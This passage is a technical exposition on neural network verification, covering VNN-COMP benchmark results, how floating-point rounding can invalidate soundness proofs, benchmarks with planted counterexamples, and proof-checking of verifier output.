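ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN left open. The competition penalises a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, and none did, so ACT received full points. But the proposers had already removed the instances for which an attack found an adversarial input, so the scores cannot show whether all 200 proofs are sound.

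The benchmark of networks with certified training shows most clearly what still takes too long to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of the six networks described earlier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He then chose ten images per network: two that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. The benchmark thus contains 42 instances that α,β-CROWN had solved within the limit and 18 that it had not.

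In the competition, with an average limit of 360 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN found 11 violations and 27 proofs. Vibecheck found 11 violations and 22 proofs, NeuralSAT found 4 and 16, and PyRAT found 10 and 6. SuperSimple found 11 violations but no proofs. The better tools differed mainly in how many proofs they completed.

More computing time helps only up to a point. A proof that must check every on/off pattern of 40 ReLUs has about 1.1 trillion parts, which would take about 15 years at 2,250 parts per second.

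Kaulen's original run timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images (5%), and these timeouts alone took almost 35 days of computing. He argues that better certified training has limited practical value if nobody can complete the proofs in a reasonable time.

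## Floating-point arithmetic: when a proof does not hold for the deployed network

The induction argument that shows a verifier is sound assumes exact arithmetic. A computer rounds the result of almost every operation, so a deployed network computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. This rarely matters if the property holds by a wide margin, but if the margin is smaller than the rounding error, the deployed network can violate a property that the verifier has correctly proved.

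Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and rounds halves up. On the input region [0, 0.13]², the exact output of the example network is never above 0.13. At the input (0.13, 0.015), the computer does the following:

1. It computes x₁ − x₂ = 0.115 and rounds this to 0.12.
2. It computes y = 0.015 + 0.12 = 0.135 and rounds this to 0.14.

The property y ≤ 0.13 is therefore true for the exact network and false for the computed one. Real computers keep about 7 significant digits in single precision and about 16 in double precision, so their errors are much smaller, but the same thing can happen in the last digit.

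### Why the result depends on the machine

In floating-point arithmetic, unlike exact arithmetic, the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, which can represent 2⁵³ but not 2⁵³ + 1. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back to 2⁵³. In the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, the result is 1.

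A neuron in a large network may add thousands of products. The software library determines the order of addition, which can depend on the processor, the available memory and how many inputs the network handles at once. If many processors share the work, the order can also change between runs.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways of computing a convolutional layer in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. The methods' rounding errors usually differed, even after a single layer. Jia and Rinard also changed one pixel of an image by up to a millionth. No ReLU switched on or off, so the exact outputs would have changed in proportion to the change in the pixel, but the computed outputs varied irregularly.

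### Inputs that contradict a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard showed that small floating-point errors can invalidate a verifier's claims. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour photographs on adversarial images, then checked them with the mixed-integer verifier MIPVerify. For each PyTorch implementation they considered, they found images that MIPVerify had declared robust and, for each image, an adversarial input inside the box around it. The adversarial inputs were ordinary single-precision images, and the networks were unmodified.

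Images like these exist for almost any classifier. The smallest margin over the box changes continuously as the image at its centre changes, so somewhere between an image that the network classifies robustly and one that it misclassifies, the margin is positive but smaller than the rounding error. In the example network, the property y ≤ 0.9 holds on a box of half-width 0.1 around (a, a) whenever a is at most 0.8, and the margin approaches zero as a rises towards 0.8.

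The verifier can also make rounding errors. MIPVerify relies on the solver Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic, so MIPVerify's proof may be wrong even for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard note that earlier researchers had seen both MIPVerify and Reluplex occasionally return incorrect results on large benchmarks.

Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of each image until it was barely robust, so their experiment does not show how often ordinary robustness proofs fail. But an attacker who can choose the inputs can look for ones that are barely robust.

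An attacker who can also choose the network has an easier task. Jia and Rinard constructed networks for which CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gives wrong results. This matters if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from a supplier it does not trust. Jia and Rinard argue that a verifier has to account for rounding both in its own calculations and in the deployed network, and that adjusting a tolerance cannot fix the problem. They also suggest using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

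### Outward rounding

An abstract analysis can enclose rounding errors in the same way it encloses other uncertainty. After each operation, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up. For the input (0.13, 0.015) and two-digit arithmetic, this gives:

1. x₁ − x₂ = 0.115, which lies in [0.11, 0.12].
2. Adding 0.015 gives [0.125, 0.135], which the analysis widens to [0.12, 0.14].

The result contains both the exact output, 0.13, and the computed output, 0.14. DeepZ and DeepPoly use outward rounding, and their developers claim both are sound under floating-point arithmetic.

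Outward rounding widens the bounds, and the extra width accumulates over the operations in a network. The analysis can no longer prove a property whose margin is smaller than this extra width. In the two-digit example it cannot prove y ≤ 0.13, which is right because the computed network violates that property. The verifier must also control the direction of every rounding. If it tracks linear formulas, it has to store each coefficient as a small interval, which roughly doubles the amount of data.

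The enclosure covers the deployed network if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order and at the same precision as the network, but it may not if the order is unknown. For example, a neuron might add 10 and four terms of 0.25, again with two digits. If the verifier adds the small terms first, it gets 1 and then 11. Every step is exact, so outward rounding changes nothing and the computed range is [11, 11]. A deployed network that starts with 10 computes 10 + 0.25 = 10.25, rounds this to 10, and does the same for each of the other three terms. Its output is 10, which lies outside the range.

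If the verifier also started with 10, it would get [10, 14], which covers both results. But no simple sorting rule is known to work for every sum. Szász and colleagues prove that neither adding the numbers from largest to smallest nor adding them in order of absolute value always produces the smallest possible output. They suspect that finding an order that does so is NP-hard.

### Verifying the network that actually runs

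Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. Their model of deployment includes the number format, the rounding rule and every order of operations the system might use. If the order can vary, one input can have several outputs, and the property must hold for all of them. Running a verifier in exact arithmetic does not make it practically sound, because it still analyses the exact network.

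Interval analysis with outward rounding is provably not practically sound in general when the order of additions is unknown, so its bounds may not contain the deployed network's output. The same limit applies to zonotopes and to linear bounds such as those of DeepPoly and CROWN, because these methods reduce to interval arithmetic, or a slightly wider version of it, when a neuron adds constants.

The tools were tested on a digit classifier modified to behave normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. Its accuracy is 98.11% in the first kind of environment and 0.11% in the second. Of the four types of modification, one responds to numerical precision. The other three respond to the order of additions and differ in how hard they are for a verifier to detect.

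The group ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, one for each combination of software library (two were used), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). They then ran eight verifiers, including MIPVerify, DeepZ, DeepPoly and β-CROWN, in ten configurations on 100 test images.

| What triggers the misbehaviour | Environments where it appeared | Configurations that certified at least one image |
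|---|---|---|
| Precision | every run at the chosen precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The easy order-sensitive network had an accuracy of 0.11% when PyTorch processed one image at a time on a GPU, but 98.11% when it processed ten at a time. Its accuracy could therefore differ greatly between testing and deployment if the batch size changed, even with the same weights.

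In the precision tests, the trigger was a floating-point precision that the verifier did not use in its own calculations. DeepZ, DeepPoly and two extensions of them detected the harder order-sensitive network, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, for example because wider intervals happened to include the bad output.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the results are weak evidence of how often rounding invalidates a proof for an honestly trained network. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should detect it anyway, because listing every order of addition that a complex system might use is very difficult. They do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect one to need strong assumptions, such as that the system always adds in the same known order, which the verifier can then follow.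 Fixed-point arithmetic is another possibility, since its rounding errors have known limits.

In the 2025 competition, PyRAT ran without a GPU, and its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* claimed floating-point soundness without restricting it to a type of processor. In 2026, when PyRAT came third, it ran on a machine with a GPU, and the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce claims floating-point soundness only "on CPU". The claim therefore does not cover the GPU calculations that PyRAT uses for large networks. Even on a CPU, a guarantee based on zonotopes and outward rounding would not automatically extend to a deployed network that adds numbers in a different order.

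### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

A verifier can also be wrong because of a bug in its code. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer) notes that these tools have more than 20,000 lines of code. A tool usually returns no evidence when it reports a proof, although it returns a counterexample that anyone can check when it reports a violation.

Comparing tools exposes a false proof only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool refuted any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

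Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this in *SoundnessBench* with networks whose counterexamples are known in advance. They choose a point in the box around an input and train the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also train the network on adversarial inputs so that it classifies the rest of the box correctly. These aims conflict because training against new adversarial inputs tends to undo earlier progress, so they keep the adversarial inputs from recent rounds of training and reuse them.

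After training, the group searches each box with a stronger attack and discards every instance in which the attack finds a counterexample or the planted point is no longer a counterexample. On the remaining instances, a verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is wrong. The benchmark also contains instances without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume that every property is false.

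The original benchmark had 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks with various architectures and activation functions. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. A tool that passes may still contain bugs that these networks do not trigger.

A developer can also test a verifier's internal bounds directly. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values lie within the bounds it computed. A value clearly outside its bound reveals an error, even if the verifier's final answer is correct.

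### How the 2026 competition checks counterexamples

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the constraints to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the inputs changes the problem. The example network satisfies y ≤ 1 on the unit square, but if the rules allow inputs to exceed their limits by 0.0001, the input (1.0001, 0) gives y = 1.0001 and appears to refute the property. One tool could then earn points for proving the property and another for refuting it.

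The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs. The organisers run the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime, on a CPU. They ignore the output that the tool itself reported. The result depends on the output from this reference run:

- If it violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
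- If it comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but the result does not count against tools that claimed a proof.
- Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect.

The middle case protects tools whose counterexample lies so close to the threshold that a slightly different calculation changes the answer. But it also lets two contradictory answers earn points. For example, the property y ≤ 1.00005 is true, so a proof of it would be correct, but the input (1, 0.3), where y = 1, would also earn points as a counterexample because it falls within the tolerance.

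Even an exact violation in the reference run shows only that one rounded calculation violated the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a borderline counterexample might not violate the property in exact arithmetic or on another machine. Using a fixed software setup makes the competition's decisions reproducible but does not remove this ambiguity.

The organisers counted 1,135 incorrect results or missing counterexamples in the regular track. Agate accounts for 955, many caused by its counterexample bug. NeuralSAT and nnenum's results on safeNLP account for 140 of the other 180. The published total does not separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples, so it is not a count of soundness errors.

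NeuralSAT received eight penalties on the competition's 60-instance version of SoundnessBench. α,β-CROWN received one, although its team had proposed the benchmark.

Five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results, but a low count is only weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox's "proofs" are unsound, yet it had only two incorrect results.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

A more reliable safeguard is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For branch and bound, the proof can follow the tree of splits. To show y ≤ 1.2 on the example network, the proof splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂ and lists the inequalities that rule out y > 1.2 in each of the two cases. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole square and that the inequalities in each case contradict one another. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split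 or found the contradictions.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds proofs of this kind to Marabou. The checker walks through the tree and adds up multiples of the linear constraints. It never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable. If rounding errors led Marabou to a false conclusion, the check fails at the affected leaf and the user gets a warning.

The proofs can be very long. A counterexample is always short, but if every true property also had a short proof, NP would equal coNP. Whether they are equal is a major open problem, and the answer may well be no.

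The checker can have errors too. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a programming language that is also a theorem prover, so they could prove that the new version accepts only valid proofs.

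Proof checking does not yet work with every kind of verifier. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* explains that a verifier analysing a smaller abstract network needs two proofs, one that the abstract network satisfies the property and one that it over-approximates the original network. The paper describes work in progress that uses Marabou for the proofs and CORA for the abstraction. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

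A checked proof guards against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but it covers only the network as described in the proof. If that description uses exact arithmetic, the deployed network can still violate the property because of rounding errors.
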